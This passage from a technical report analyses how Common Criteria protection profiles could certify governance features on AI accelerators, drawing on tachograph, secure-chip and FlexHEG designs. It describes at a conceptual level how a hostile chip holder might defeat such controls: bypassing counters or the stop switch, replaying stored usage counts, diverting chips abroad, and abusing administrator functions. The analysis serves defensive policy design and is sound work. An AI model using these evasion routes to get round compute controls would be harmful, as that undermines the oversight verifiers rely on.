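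The European Commission's *Digital Tachograph External GNSS Facility (EGF PP)* (2021) covers a receiver for global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS and the EU's Galileo, in its own housing. BSI certified version 1.10 on 2 June 2021, and the certificate is valid until 1 June 2031, according to its catalogue entry (BSI (2021)). The profile's reference section still gives the version as 1.09.

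The only primary asset is GNSS data, meaning position, time, speed over the ground and the status of the receiver and satellites. Its integrity and authenticity need protection. The profile lists six threats:

- T.Environment: physical attacks on the device, for example with heat, electromagnetic fields or an altered power supply
- T.Hardware: changes to the device's hardware
- T.GNSS_Data: adding, changing or deleting data that the device has processed or stored
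- T.Security_Data: learning or changing keys, which could allow someone to connect a substitute device
- T.Software: changes to the device's code
- T.Tests: use of leftover test modes or back doors

Four of the six threats mention the availability of GNSS data, yet the asset table requires only integrity and authenticity. A location profile should avoid this mismatch, because losing the signal is the simplest way to hide a location.

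None of the six threats mentions a false satellite signal from a nearby transmitter. Galileo's defence, Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), lets a receiver check that a navigation message came from Galileo. The receiver has to implement OSNMA, but the European Commission leaves the mechanism to the receiver and places it outside the profile's scope. A laboratory could therefore find that a receiver meets the profile without testing whether it rejects forged messages. The vehicle unit profile doesn't address this either, because its threat T.Location_Data covers only the connection between an external receiver and the unit. A vendor may treat that threat as not applicable if the receiver is built in.

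Under OE.Antenna_Clear, an objective for the environment, the antenna must be connected and sited so that it can receive signals. A driver who covers it with metal defeats the objective without attacking anything the laboratory examined. Under the 2016 wording of the regulation, which the EU has since amended, the unit doesn't record motion conflicts while it has no position. It records a receiver fault only after three continuous hours without a position, so a driver who blocked the antenna for two hours would trigger neither event.

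### The assumptions that carry the scheme

The vehicle unit profile has twelve assumptions, most of them about public authorities or the businesses they supervise. If an assumption fails, a certified unit can work as designed and still hold a false record.

The assumption A.Approv_Workshops is that EU member states approve and regularly check the workshops that install and calibrate tachographs, and A.Faithful_Calibration is that those workshops enter the proper settings. A bribed workshop could instead enter settings that reduce every recorded speed by a tenth. The unit would accept the workshop's genuine card and PIN and store the settings. At a true 80 km/h it would record 72, and the satellite comparison wouldn't trigger because the difference is below 10 km/h. The unit keeps details of its five most recent calibrations, so an honest workshop might notice the change later.

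A.Inspections, the assumption that someone periodically inspects and calibrates the equipment, matters most for tampering outside the unit. A magnet beside a genuine motion sensor might stop it from registering movement. The sensor would still authenticate correctly and send well-protected messages, all showing the lorry as stationary. The satellite comparison should produce a conflict, but without inspections the magnet could stay in place for years, and the unit overwrites its oldest log entries when the log is full.

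A.Controls is the assumption that law enforcement officers check tachographs regularly and at random, including through security audits and visual inspection. Without these checks, the unit's warnings would reach only the driver, who may have caused the fault, and if the checks were predictable, the driver could remove the magnet beforehand. According to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)405* (2024), second-generation units help by sending data by radio to roadside readers, so officers can look for signs of manipulation and choose which vehicles to stop.

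Under A.Card_Traceability, authorities keep track of the cards they issue and use lists of invalid ones during security audits. A related assumption is that each driver has only one valid card. A driver with two could drive nine hours on the first and several more on the second. The unit would record both periods accurately, but they would look like lawful days worked by two different drivers.

A.Compliant_Drivers is the strangest of the profile's twelve assumptions, because the attacker may be a driver. Under it, drivers use their cards as instructed and correctly select any activity that they have to enter by hand. The assumption covers what the device can't measure, since the motion sensor and satellite receiver can't show whether the driver of a parked lorry is asleep or unloading pallets. If the driver selects "rest" while unloading, the unit stores a false entry.

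This last assumption fails in practice. The European Commission's *Implementation in 2021-2022 of Regulation (EC) No 561/2006* (2024) reports that drivers' unloading work often appears in the records as rest. Most of the other assumptions depend on authorities that can enter a garage or stop a lorry, and a verifier of AI chips may not have such powers in another country.

### How the scheme has fared

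The same report has figures on how far A.Controls holds. EU law requires member states to check at least 3% of the days that drivers work. In 2021 and 2022 the average was 4.7%, but six countries fell short, and the share ranged from 0.5% in Malta to 21.3% in Romania. A vehicle unit's certificate is the same in every member state, even though it relies on these checks. Across the EU, the number of officers trained to analyse digital tachograph records fell from 20,058 in the previous two years to 17,081, and the number of devices they had for the work fell from 13,031 to 8,336.

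Inspectors found 3.81 offences per 100 working days examined at company premises, against 2.11 at the roadside. The European Commission concludes that checks at premises are more efficient. The higher rate may be partly because inspectors there can compare many drivers' records, or because they choose companies they already suspect.

Member states reported about 3.03 million offences of all kinds in 2021 and 2022, up from 2.25 million in the previous two years. Offences involving recording equipment rose from 9% to 12% of the total, or from roughly 200,000 to 360,000. These figures can't show how common manipulation is, because the recording equipment category combines manipulation and misuse with equipment that doesn't work properly. Inspectors also visited 44% more companies than before, so they would probably have found more offences even if drivers' behaviour had not changed.

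The figures also come too early to test the 2021 profiles, which cover only the second version of the second-generation tachograph. The first version became compulsory in newly registered vehicles on 15 June 2019 and the second on 21 August 2023, after the reporting period ended. To judge whether the newer devices have reduced cheating, the Commission would need to know, for each version, how many vehicles officers checked and how many cases of manipulation were proven.

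## Choosing what is evaluated and which kind of document to write

The tachograph scheme has a separate profile for each of its four devices, and some of the easiest ways to cheat exploit the gaps between them. The writer of a governance profile must similarly decide which parts of the accelerator belong to the target of evaluation before listing any threats.

Under Common Criteria (2022), the target may be a whole product, part of one, or several products together. Everything else is its environment, even if it is on the same piece of silicon. The standard's one firm rule about this choice is that nobody may present the evaluation of a part as the evaluation of the whole product. A vendor that certified only a security chip on the board could not honestly advertise the accelerator as certified.

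### Four places to draw the boundary

| Target of evaluation | Main parts of the environment | Size of the evaluation | Attack that stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole accelerator | Server, network, landmark servers, issuer's keys | Very large | Interfering with messages outside the accelerator |
| Governance block on the die | Compute units, memory, board, driver software | Moderate | Feeding the block false readings or ignoring its commands |
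| Separate security chip on the board | The accelerator and the wiring between the two | Small | The same, and moving the chip to another board |
| Enclosure with its own processor | Power, cooling, network, whoever sets the rules | Large, with unfamiliar physical tests | Getting through the enclosure unnoticed |

If the target included the whole accelerator, the evaluation would cover everything between a meter and the work it measures. But at EAL4 the vendor would have to describe the entire design down to its modules, though in less detail for those with no security role. Any revision of the chip could put the certificate's validity in question. AVA_VAN.5 would also be hard to reach, because designers of arithmetic units aim for speed and don't usually add the shields and sensors found in a passport chip.

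A separate security chip is the cheapest option, since vendors already sell chips with certificates under the secure integrated circuit profile. But the holder could unsolder the chip, leave it near a landmark server in an approved country and ship the accelerator elsewhere. Designers could prevent this by making the accelerator run only with its own security chip, much as a vehicle unit authenticates its motion sensor. The accelerator would then need its own key and check, both outside the target of evaluation.

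A block on the die avoids that problem because the holder can hardly remove it without destroying the compute units, but its weakness is its connection to those units.

### The enclosure in the FlexHEG proposal

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, proposes putting the boundary around the whole assembly. In a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, a tamper-proof enclosure holds an AI chip, its memory and a "guarantee processor". One enclosure could also hold several chips.

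The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read all the data and instructions that pass in either direction, and some of the AI chip's internal state. It can also encrypt what leaves the enclosure and sign claims about the work done inside. Guarantee processors in different enclosures could authenticate one another and combine their records. A developer could then prove that training a model took less than a certain amount of computation without disclosing the exact figure.

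If someone tampers with the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secrets on both chips, including the key used to sign claims. It could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently, so that the holder would not have a working accelerator without controls. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit apart from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

An enclosure might let a profile writer leave most of the AI chip out of the target. The chip would belong to the environment, but the holder could not reach it without breaking a barrier that the laboratory had tested. The target would still need to include the guarantee processor, the tamper sensors and the connections to the AI chip.

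Other features of the proposal fit Common Criteria less well. Guarantee processors might have to install new firmware every three months or block their chips, but a certificate covers only one version. The power to set the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states, so the profile would have to define who may change them.

Petrie and colleagues want the FlexHEG design to be open source, so that rival states can check it, and strong enough to resist those states. Unlike passport chip makers, a FlexHEG maker could not count on attackers having to reverse-engineer a secret design, so the physical barrier would have to make up for that lost protection. The AI chip inside would have little protection of its own against a state laboratory that got through the enclosure without triggering the sensors. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible,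 but acknowledge that early versions may have to compromise on security.

### A well-protected block with nothing to govern

The closest existing model for a block on the die is Eurosmart's *Secure Sub-System in System-on-Chip (3S in SoC) Protection Profile* (2023). A system-on-chip combines many components on one chip, as in a phone. The secure subsystem is one block of that chip, with its own processor, memories and random number generator. Its uses include payments, SIM functions and key storage. BSI (2023) certified version 1.8 of the profile on 20 December 2023, and the certificate is valid until December 2033. The profile requires at least EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5 and three other additions.

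The block has a fixed layout, so a designer can place it in another host chip and reuse the evaluation if the interfaces, manufacturing process and production sites stay the same. The evaluation doesn't cover the development of the host chip. This arrangement would suit an accelerator vendor, which could change its compute units every year and keep the same governance block.

Eurosmart treats the host chip as untrusted. The host supplies the block's power and reset signal, and sometimes its clock, so an attacker might manipulate the host's power management to make the block leak secrets. The profile also includes T.Insecure-State, a threat that is not in the secure integrated circuit profile. In this threat, an attacker disturbs the block as it starts up, perhaps to load hostile software or give the block a false identity. By default, the block may exchange data with the rest of the chip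 but must not depend on it for security.

Such independence is right for a SIM, whose secrets are all inside the block, but a usage meter needs data from outside it. If the holder altered the accelerator's other firmware so that half the counters in the compute units stopped reporting, the block would sign half the true total.

A licence can fail in the opposite direction, when the block correctly finds that the licence has expired and sends a command to stop, but the holder has bypassed the switch and the compute units keep running. A laboratory could pass this block at AVA_VAN.5, and the certificate would be accurate even though the accelerator would be under no control. This problem affects location verification less, because the block itself answers the landmark server and is on the same die as the compute units.

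A governance block therefore needs isolation in one direction only. The compute units should have no way to read or change the block, but the block must be able to observe them reliably and send them a command that always takes effect. Eurosmart allows a block's security to depend on other parts of the host chip, but the vendor must describe the dependency in its security target and add requirements as needed. A governance profile should include those requirements itself, so that every vendor has to meet them.

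The author also has to decide how much of the compute units to include in the target. If the target stops at the edge of the block, the evaluators won't test the counters, but if it includes every circuit that can do arithmetic, it covers nearly the whole accelerator. A workable compromise is to include the counters, the switch and the wires that connect them to the block, though a path around the counters would still defeat a meter.

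### Evaluating the block and its link together

Vendors may hope to certify the block once and then combine it with different accelerators. Common Criteria has three models of how components fit together:

- Layered composition: one component runs on top of another and uses its functions, as an operating system runs on a smart card chip.
- Bi-directional composition: two separate components communicate over a defined channel, and both help to protect it.
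- Embedded composition: one component works inside a larger one, usually without separation, so either might bypass the other's protections.

A governance block and its compute units resemble the bi-directional or embedded model, but the standard provides evaluation techniques only for layered products.

The main technique is composite evaluation, which already lets the evaluators of a passport's software reuse the evaluation results for its chip. In the standard's terms, the chip is the base component and its software or firmware is the dependent component. The firmware developer receives the chip's security target and guidance on using the chip's protections properly. The evaluators check that the firmware follows this guidance, and they assess vulnerabilities in the combined product.

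The firmware may not rely on any function that the chip's evaluation left out, and the chip's assurance level must be at least as high as the one the vendor wants for the whole product. A composite product can reach AVA_VAN.5, which covers attackers with high attack potential. The standard's ACO class provides an alternative technique for combining two products that laboratories have evaluated separately. That technique covers attack potential only up to "enhanced-basic", two steps below high, so it would be too weak against a hostile state.

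In a composite evaluation of a governance block, the hardware could be the base component and the firmware the dependent component. The link to the compute units is harder to place. Common Criteria allows a composite target to contain parts that are independent of the base, and counts them as part of the dependent component. A vendor might classify the link's counters and switch this way, but a certification body could object that composite evaluation assumes one layer on top of another. Evaluating the block, its firmware and the link as a single target would be safer.

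### Four kinds of document

A stand-alone profile gives its author the most freedom but takes the most work to write, because it has to contain every threat, objective and requirement. The author can reduce the work by claiming conformance to an older profile. Eurosmart did this with the secure subsystem profile, which conforms to the 2014 edition of the secure integrated circuit profile and keeps that profile's seven threats under the same names.

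A functional package, such as the five optional ones in the secure integrated circuit profile, can't contain assurance requirements, and evaluators examine it only as part of a profile or security target that includes it. Eurosmart's *Security IC Platform Augmentation Package*, for example, extends the 2014 profile to chips that keep data in a separate memory chip, whether or not the evaluation covers that memory. The package applies only to security chips, not to other systems-on-chip, so an accelerator vendor could not adopt it unchanged.

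In a modular approach, a profile module adds requirements for a particular technology to a base profile, and a profile configuration specifies which profiles and modules are used together. In the standard's example, a Bluetooth module, a wireless networking module or both can extend a profile for an operating system or a mobile device, which gives six configurations. A base profile for the governance block with one module each for location, metering and licensing would allow seven combinations with at least one module.

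A configuration can also set different assurance requirements for different functions of one product. An author might require AVA_VAN.5 for the block's keys and a lower level for the link. This would save money, but a holder who wants a low meter reading would then attack the link.

A collaborative profile is the work of an international technical community of vendors, laboratories and government certification schemes. For example, Google, Samsung, two laboratories and the American and British schemes contributed to DSC-iTC's *collaborative Protection Profile for Dedicated Security Component* (2025). Wide participation should make a profile easier to accept abroad, which would matter for a treaty. The process can also be slow. DSC-iTC published the first version of its profile in September 2020, the second in October 2024 and version 2.1 in November 2025.

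### How closely vendors must follow the profile

Every profile has to state one of three conformance types. Common Criteria doesn't recognise partial conformance under any of them.

Under strict conformance, a vendor may add to the profile's threats, objectives and requirements but not drop any. The vendor may also add assumptions, but not one that removes a threat the product itself is supposed to counter. An accelerator vendor therefore couldn't avoid having to counter the physical attacks in the profile by assuming that guards protect the data centre.

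Demonstrable conformance lets a vendor depart from the profile's wording and solution if it can show the result is equivalent or more restrictive. One vendor might then use a block on the die to meet the profile, while another uses an enclosure. This could help if rival states made their own chips under a treaty, but the states would have to trust the evaluators' judgement that the two designs were equivalent.

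Under exact conformance, the vendor fills in the profile's blanks, chooses among any options it offers, and may claim nothing else. *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), from the testing laboratory atsec, associates exact conformance with a specification-based approach, and strict and demonstrable conformance with an attack-based approach that uses the evaluation assurance levels.

Strict conformance seems the best choice for governance features. It lets vendors add protections, and the verifier knows that a vendor's security target includes every threat in the profile. A profile that required exact conformance could not claim conformance to any other profile, so it could not formally build on Eurosmart's.

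### What existing profiles already cover

| What the governance block needs | Existing text to reuse | What the author must add |
|---|---|---|
| A signing key that the holder can't extract | Core of the secure subsystem profile | Little |
| Proof of which accelerator is answering | Authentication package of the secure integrated circuit profile | A different key for each accelerator |
| Firmware updates in the data centre | Package Loader 2, or the secure update package of the secure subsystem profile | Who may approve an update |
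| A stored count that the holder can't wind back | External memory packages of the secure subsystem profile | What the count measures |
| A trustworthy link to the compute units | The rule that vendors describe dependencies | The link's own requirements |
| Distance measurement, metering and licence checks | None | Nearly everything |

The external memory packages deal with an attack in which the holder restores old data. A governance block might keep its running total in a memory chip on the board. The holder could copy that chip's contents on the first of the month and write them back on the thirtieth. Encryption and signatures would not reveal the change, because the old contents are genuine. Eurosmart therefore requires protection of "freshness", which means that the memory must always hold the result of the block's latest change.

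The dedicated security component profile is less useful than its title suggests. It covers components that protect keys and other secrets inside a larger device, and vendors can reuse the evidence from one component's evaluation for every device that contains it. DSC-iTC includes requirements for resistance to fault injection and physical attack, including the FPT_PHP.3 requirement that passport chips must meet. But it requires only AVA_VAN.1, the lowest vulnerability component, at which evaluators look for publicly known weaknesses and assume an attacker with basic attack potential. A verifier would therefore learn little from its certificates about resistance to a state laboratory.

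The profile also includes a factory reset function, which is useful when selling a phone but might let the holder of a meter erase its records. An author could still borrow from the profile's requirements for roots of trust (the components whose correct behaviour everything else relies on) and from its section on describing interfaces for composite evaluations.

Anyone who combines these texts should check their editions. The secure subsystem profile conforms to the 2014 secure integrated circuit profile, not to version 2.0. All three current profiles use the 2022 edition of Common Criteria, but ISO (2026) published a new edition of the standard's first part in May, so a profile author would need to ask the certification body which edition it will accept.

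### A running example

Suppose a vendor designs a new data-centre accelerator with a governance block on the same die as the compute units. The block has its own processor, its own random number generator and a signing key unique to that accelerator. Its firmware answers landmark servers, adds up the work done and checks licences.

The block connects to the compute units through counters that record completed work, wires that carry the readings and commands, and a switch that stops the compute units when the block withdraws permission. All the block's messages to the outside world pass through the server's software and network connection, which the holder controls. The block stores its running total in a memory chip on the board.

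The target of evaluation consists of the block, its firmware, the link and the guidance documents. The environment includes the rest of the compute units, the board and its memory chip, the driver software, the server, the landmark servers and the system where the issuer keeps its keys.

The document is a new profile that requires strict conformance. Its core covers the block and the link, and a separate optional functional package covers each of location verification, metering and licensing. Packages are enough because every function has to meet the same assurance level. The new profile would follow the secure subsystem profile wherever possible, but could claim conformance to it only if the evaluators accepted that a block with a link into the compute units still counts as isolated from the rest of the chip.

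## Stating assets, parties and assumptions when the chip's holder is the adversary

The security problem definition usually starts with the assets. Common Criteria defines an asset as an "entity that the owner of the target of evaluation (TOE) presumably places value on". In the running example, the owner is normally the holder, who bought the accelerator with the governance block inside it. A holder who wants to understate its usage places no value on an accurate count, so under a literal reading of the definition the count would not be an asset. Falsifying the count would then not be a threat, because a threat is a harmful action against an asset.

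The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) corrects the entries for "administrator" and "extended security requirement" in the standard's list of terms but does not change the entry for "asset".

The general model in Common Criteria is looser. It describes owners of information who set requirements for the products that store and process it, but who need not own those products. It also calls consumers "risk owners" and states that the fundamental purpose of evaluation is to meet their needs. A verifier is a risk owner in this sense, even if it never touches the chip, because it bears the risk of a false report. An author can reasonably read "owner" as the owner of the asset, and should explain this in the profile so that evaluators don't have to guess.

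A cautious author could also state the need as an organisational security policy, for example that every completed unit of work must increase the count. Legislators, regulators and the organisation that controls the product's environment can all make such policies, and a policy doesn't depend on anyone valuing an asset. But policies don't describe attackers, so a profile that relied on them alone would omit the possibility that the holder may cheat. It is better to include both a policy and a threat.

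Common Criteria allows an author to take the verifier's side. It treats the security problem definition as axiomatic, so the author's reasons for choosing it fall outside the standard. An author could therefore leave out the holder's interests entirely and still get the profile certified.

### How payment cards and tachographs get round the definition

Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales also tie the value of the assets to the user. This mostly works for a payment card, because the cardholder and the bank both lose if a thief extracts a key. Their interests differ over a balance stored on the card, since a dishonest cardholder would like to increase it, and the profile doesn't specify whose fraud it is meant to prevent. The wording causes little trouble, partly because banks usually keep legal ownership of the cards they issue. A company would likewise keep ownership of accelerators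 it leased out, but not of those it sold.

The tachograph is a closer analogue to an AI accelerator, since a haulage company can own the device that records its drivers' offences. The protection profile for the tachograph's vehicle unit is the *Common Criteria Protection Profile Digital Tachograph Vehicle Unit (VU PP)* (2021), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The profile's asset tables list the properties to maintain, chosen according to EU law, rather than each asset's value to the owner.

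A governance profile could use the same kind of table, with one more column for the party that relies on the property. It would also need a substitute for EU law, such as an export regulation or, between rival states, a treaty.

### Who wants what

The table below sets out the parties in the running example. It is an illustration, like the threats and objectives that follow.

| Party | What it values | Whom it distrusts |
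|---|---|---|
| Holder | Its model weights, the secrecy of its workloads, continued operation, and true reports about itself | The issuer and chip maker, who could spy on the accelerator or stop it; the verifier, who might collect more than agreed |
| Verifier | True and complete reports, each from a chip it can identify | The holder; a cloud customer behind a shell company; a chip maker that wants the holder's business |
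| Issuer | The secrecy of its signing keys, and chips that obey only genuine permissions | The holder, who might copy or reuse a permission; its own staff; a chip maker that kept a way round the licence check |
| Chip maker | Its designs, its firmware keys and its customers' confidence | The holder, who might copy the design; an issuer whose mistakes could stop customers' chips |
| Cloud customer | Its models and data, uninterrupted service and a correct bill | The holder, who runs the machine; other customers on it; the verifier |

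Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has in effect copied the model. Workload secrecy is a separate asset because a competitor could learn something useful without seeing any weights. For example, a sharp rise in a company's usage over three months might reveal that it was training a large new model. Continued operation matters because idle accelerators are expensive and may cause services that depend on them to fail.

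One organisation can have several of these roles. A cloud company that trains its own models is both holder and customer. A chip maker might also issue the licences, and the holder would then lose a safeguard, because one company could both write the firmware and decide which chips may run.

The table lists the holder both as someone to protect and as the main attacker, so the author should name the attacker in each threat rather than begin with "An attacker may", the wording used in the secure integrated circuit profile. Common Criteria allows this, and also allows a description of the attacker's expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation. The holder has unusually good opportunities because it controls the accelerator's power, cooling and network and can open as many samples as it can spare. If the holder is a state, its resources also affect the assurance level.

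### Protecting the holder from the issuer and the chip maker

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in the H20, an accelerator designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

Outsiders can't easily check such a denial, and existing profiles offer them little help. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the American Common Criteria scheme, publishes the *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* (2026) for servers, desktop computers and laptops, including any graphics processors in them. The profile assumes that the people who develop and build a platform are not hostile and that nobody has compromised the manufacturer's root signing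 key. It also assumes that the platform's roots of trust contain no malicious functions, and explains that nobody can verify their integrity. These assumptions may satisfy an American agency buying laptops from a familiar supplier, but they exclude the threats that would most worry a Chinese data centre running American accelerators.

The Joint Research Centre does mention back doors, in the threat T.Tests. But the attacker there uses a back door that already exists, and the profile relies on the manufacturer to remove its test commands before the device leaves the factory. Common Criteria itself lists the intentional addition of malicious code as one source of vulnerabilities, so an author is free to treat the chip maker as an attacker. Four threats might cover the holder's concerns:

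- T.Hidden_Command: the chip maker uses an undocumented command to stop or slow the accelerator.
- T.Excess_Report: the governance block sends out more than the profile permits, such as detailed readings that show what kind of model is running.
- T.Hostile_Update: the issuer signs new firmware that spies on the holder or damages its work.
- T.Forged_Report: the chip maker keeps a copy of the block's signing key and uses it to "prove" that the accelerator is in a forbidden country.

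The running example's layout already gives some protection. The wires between the block and the compute units carry only counts and commands, so even hostile firmware has no route to the memory that holds the weights. An objective could require every vendor to keep that separation, and evaluators could check it in the circuit descriptions they receive at EAL4.

To counter T.Excess_Report, the block could sign its messages but not encrypt them. All of them pass through the holder's server, so the holder could read each one and compare it with a published format. A block built to leak information could still hide a few bits in its signatures, because many signature methods use a fresh random number for each signature and the block could choose those numbers. A method that allows only one valid signature per message would prevent this.

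The block might also send signals through the timing of its messages. The holder's server could even out the delays before usage reports, but not before replies to a landmark server, because the verifier calculates distance from those delays. The profile's author would have to decide how much leakage of the holder's information to accept in exchange for that measurement.

T.Forged_Report is easier to deal with. The block can make its own key pair with its random number generator and never release the private key, so the chip maker registers only the public key. This works only if nobody can predict the generator's output, so the random number requirements of the secure integrated circuit profile matter as much to the holder as to the verifier.

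To counter T.Hostile_Update, the block might accept new firmware only if both the issuer and an organisation that the holder trusts had signed it. A holder that had found a way to cheat would then have a reason to persuade that organisation not to sign the fix. The profile would need a rule for such disputes, perhaps that the block keeps running the old firmware but includes the version number in its reports, so that the verifier can decide how far to trust them.

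T.Hidden_Command is the hardest of the four threats to address. Evaluators can search the design for undocumented commands, but a dishonest maker could show them one design and manufacture another. A state holder with its own chip laboratory and access to the design could open some of its accelerators and compare them with the design, but most companies couldn't. An issuer that wanted to harm the holder might not need a hidden command, because it could refuse to renew a licence, a problem the licensing package has to address.

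The holder also needs protection when it sells used accelerators, because the buyer shouldn't be able to read the holder's usage history. Tachographs are a precedent, because a haulage company can lock the driver data from its own period of use, and the vehicle unit then won't release that data to another company.

### An earlier attempt to write profiles for opposed interests

In *Protection Profiles for Remailer Mixes*, Rannenberg and Iachello (2000) tried to write profiles for a product whose operators and users have reason to distrust each other. The product was a mix, a server that forwards e-mail so that observers can't match senders with recipients. The operator of a mix could betray its users by keeping records.

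Rannenberg and Iachello were responding to complaints about older evaluation criteria, such as the American "Orange Book" of the 1980s and its European successor of 1991. Critics said that these criteria mainly protected system operators and ignored the possibility that operators and manufacturers might be dangerous. The criteria lacked "multilateral security", which considers the security needs of users and customers as well as those of operators.

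In one past evaluation, a product had a function for logging only selected users' activities. The evaluators saw no need to examine it, because if it failed, the product would log everyone and the operator would lose no data. But that failure would have seriously breached the users' privacy. A usage meter could fail in the same way, by sending the verifier a detailed trace of the holder's work instead of a monthly total. An author who thought only about the verifier would not count this as a failure.

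By 2000 the Common Criteria catalogue had a class of privacy requirements with four families. Anonymity hides who used a service, and pseudonymity does the same but keeps the user accountable. Unlinkability prevents others from connecting several uses to the same person, and unobservability hides that anyone is using the service. Rannenberg and Iachello installed and ran a mix for a couple of weeks, then wrote three profiles: one for a single mix, one for several mixes and one from the users' side. They concluded that the catalogue was good enough for the task but needed improvement.

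They proposed two new families, information retention control and distribution of trust, and a revised version of unlinkability. The new families address weaknesses they had found in the older criteria, which encouraged collecting data over limiting it and dealt poorly with systems that have no single administrator.

A governance profile has similar needs. It might limit how long the block keeps detailed readings after adding them to the total, or require two organisations to consent to a firmware update. It would be sensible to search the 2022 catalogue for suitable components before defining new ones. Unlinkability needs more care, because the verifier has to link reports to a particular chip, while a cloud customer may not want anyone to link its jobs to one another. The block can meet both needs if it reports on the chip's work as a whole and never records which customer the work was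 for.

Rannenberg and Iachello wrote a separate profile for users. A single profile seems safer for accelerators, because with two, a vendor might certify its product only against the one its government required. If the single profile demands strict conformance, the vendor has to meet both the verifier's needs and the holder's.

### Which borrowed assumptions still hold

An author who borrows threats from a certified profile may also copy its assumptions. These need more checking than the threats because laboratories don't test them. The author needs to check whether each assumption remains true when the chip's holder runs the data centre, and after someone resells the chip.

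A.Process-Sec-IC is the secure integrated circuit profile's assumption that companies guard the chip on its way to the end consumer. This is plausible for the makers of boards and servers, since they have valuable stock to protect. The assumption does not cover what the holder does once the accelerators are running.

Its greatest weakness is diversion, the passing of an accelerator to a forbidden buyer or country after the chip maker has delivered it. Suppose a distributor in an approved country orders a thousand accelerators and ships them on to a forbidden one. If the distributor counts as the end consumer, the assumption held and the diversion happened afterwards. If the end consumer is the data centre that finally runs the chips, the distributor broke the assumption, and the certificate doesn't cover the result. Either way, none of the laboratory's tests would reveal the diversion.

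NIAP makes a similar assumption, that a platform keeps its integrity until it reaches the site where it will operate. Diverted accelerators can satisfy this assumption, because a smuggler wants them to arrive in working order.

Neither assumption covers resale some years later. A holder that has quietly sold its accelerators has good reason not to report the sale, whereas a traveller will usually report a stolen passport. An attacker could also buy cheap used accelerators to destroy while practising.

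A.Resp-Appl, which concerns how the embedded software treats sensitive data, can't remain an assumption in the running example, whoever holds the chip. Common Criteria permits assumptions only about the environment, and the governance firmware is inside the target of evaluation. The author has to replace the assumption with requirements on the firmware, which evaluators will then test. This is better for the verifier, and is one benefit of including both hardware and firmware in the target of evaluation.

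Whether the tachograph profiles' assumptions about inspection hold for AI chips depends on where the data centre is. They may well hold if it is in the verifier's own country or if a treaty gives inspectors access. A single visit could then cover thousands of accelerators, which is far more efficient than stopping lorries. But a data centre can operate for years in a country that refuses inspectors entry, and if chips are resold without being reported, inspectors wouldn't know which building to visit.

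In its use case for servers in a secure data centre, NIAP adds no physical requirements because it assumes the building protects the machines. The holder's guards would keep out thieves and inspectors but not the holder's own engineers, so the assumption could be true and still give the verifier no protection. NIAP also describes an enhanced-security use case for servers that the building may not protect, and adds physical requirements for it.

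Even for that enhanced use, NIAP still assumes that administrators act in the interest of the organisation, and doesn't expect the platform to withstand a malicious one. This assumption may also be true in the holder's data centre, which is a problem because loyal administrators would follow the holder's instructions, and these might include switching off the meter. After a resale, the same would apply to the new owner's administrators.

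NIAP also assumes that administrators install firmware updates when they receive them. A holder would have good reason to postpone an update that closed a loophole in the meter, though it would install one that made its accelerators faster.

### What to do when an assumption fails

The author can turn a failed assumption into a threat. Under Common Criteria, an objective for the product can't trace back to an assumption, so the product doesn't have to resist administrators as long as the profile assumes they are trustworthy. If the profile instead lists misuse of management functions by the holder's administrators as a threat, the author has to provide at least one objective that addresses it. For instance, the product might offer the holder no command that changes the count or disables reporting. The laboratory would then test this, and the vendor would pay for the extra design work and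 evaluation.

A chip can't prevent some threats, such as being moved across a border. However, the standard counts timely detection of an attack as a way to mitigate its effects, if someone can then respond. A protection profile can therefore list diversion as a threat and set one objective for the governance block to prove its identity on request, and another for the verifier to send requests regularly and investigate any chip that doesn't respond.

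Moving a duty to the verifier works best when the holder doesn't want to perform it. The verifier wants accurate records, so it has a motive to keep the register of chips, check firmware versions and arrange inspections. These duties become objectives for the environment, which the laboratory doesn't test either. The author should also ask whether the verifier has the power to perform them, since an export control agency may have no right to enter a foreign building.

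Penalties can help where access is lacking. For the example objective that administrators do not behave maliciously, Common Criteria suggests that the consumer could write punitive sanctions into the administrators' contracts. The verifier has no contract with the holder's staff, but an export agency could attach similar conditions to a licence and refuse future sales to a company that broke them. This would deter a cloud company that expects to buy again next year, but would do little to deter a shell company that closes after one order.

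If neither the product nor the verifier can support a claim, the author can narrow it. For example, a profile might claim only that the product detects the diversion of accelerators that are switched on and connected, and state that it can't locate one that never answers. The verifier would then know to treat long silence as a warning sign. A narrow claim appeals less to politicians, and if it is too narrow, the certificate may not be worth paying for. But a narrow claim is more useful to the verifier than a broad one that depends on the holder's honesty.

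The assumptions above could become the following text in a governance profile. Most need only one of these remedies, but A.Process-Sec-IC needs several.

| Borrowed assumption | Remedy | Illustrative replacement |
|---|---|---|
| A.Process-Sec-IC | Keep it until the first delivery, then add a threat, a duty for the verifier and a narrower claim | T.Diversion: the holder moves or sells an accelerator against the verifier's rules. OE.Register: the verifier records each chip and its declared holder, and investigates silence |
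| A.Resp-Appl | Replace it with requirements on the product | O.Firmware: the firmware counts, signs and reports only as the profile specifies |
| Tachograph inspections | Give the duty to the verifier | OE.Inspection: the verifier has a legal right to inspect declared sites, and uses it at unpredictable times |
| NIAP's physical protection | Turn it into a threat | T.Holder_Physical: the holder opens, probes or alters the accelerator in its own laboratory |
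| NIAP's trusted administrators | Turn it into a threat | T.Holder_Admin: the holder's administrators use management functions to disable or mislead the block |
| NIAP's regular updates | Give the duty to the verifier | OE.Version: the verifier gives no credit to reports from firmware with known flaws |

Evaluators can catch some of these mistakes in a draft. According to Common Criteria, evaluating a profile can show that an assumption is unrealistic for the type of product, and therefore unacceptable. A draft that named the holder as an attacker but assumed that the holder's administrators were trustworthy would contradict itself, and a careful evaluator should send it back. The inspection objective is harder to judge, because its wording would be the same whether or not any government had agreed to let the inspectors in.

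## What a profile for location verification would state

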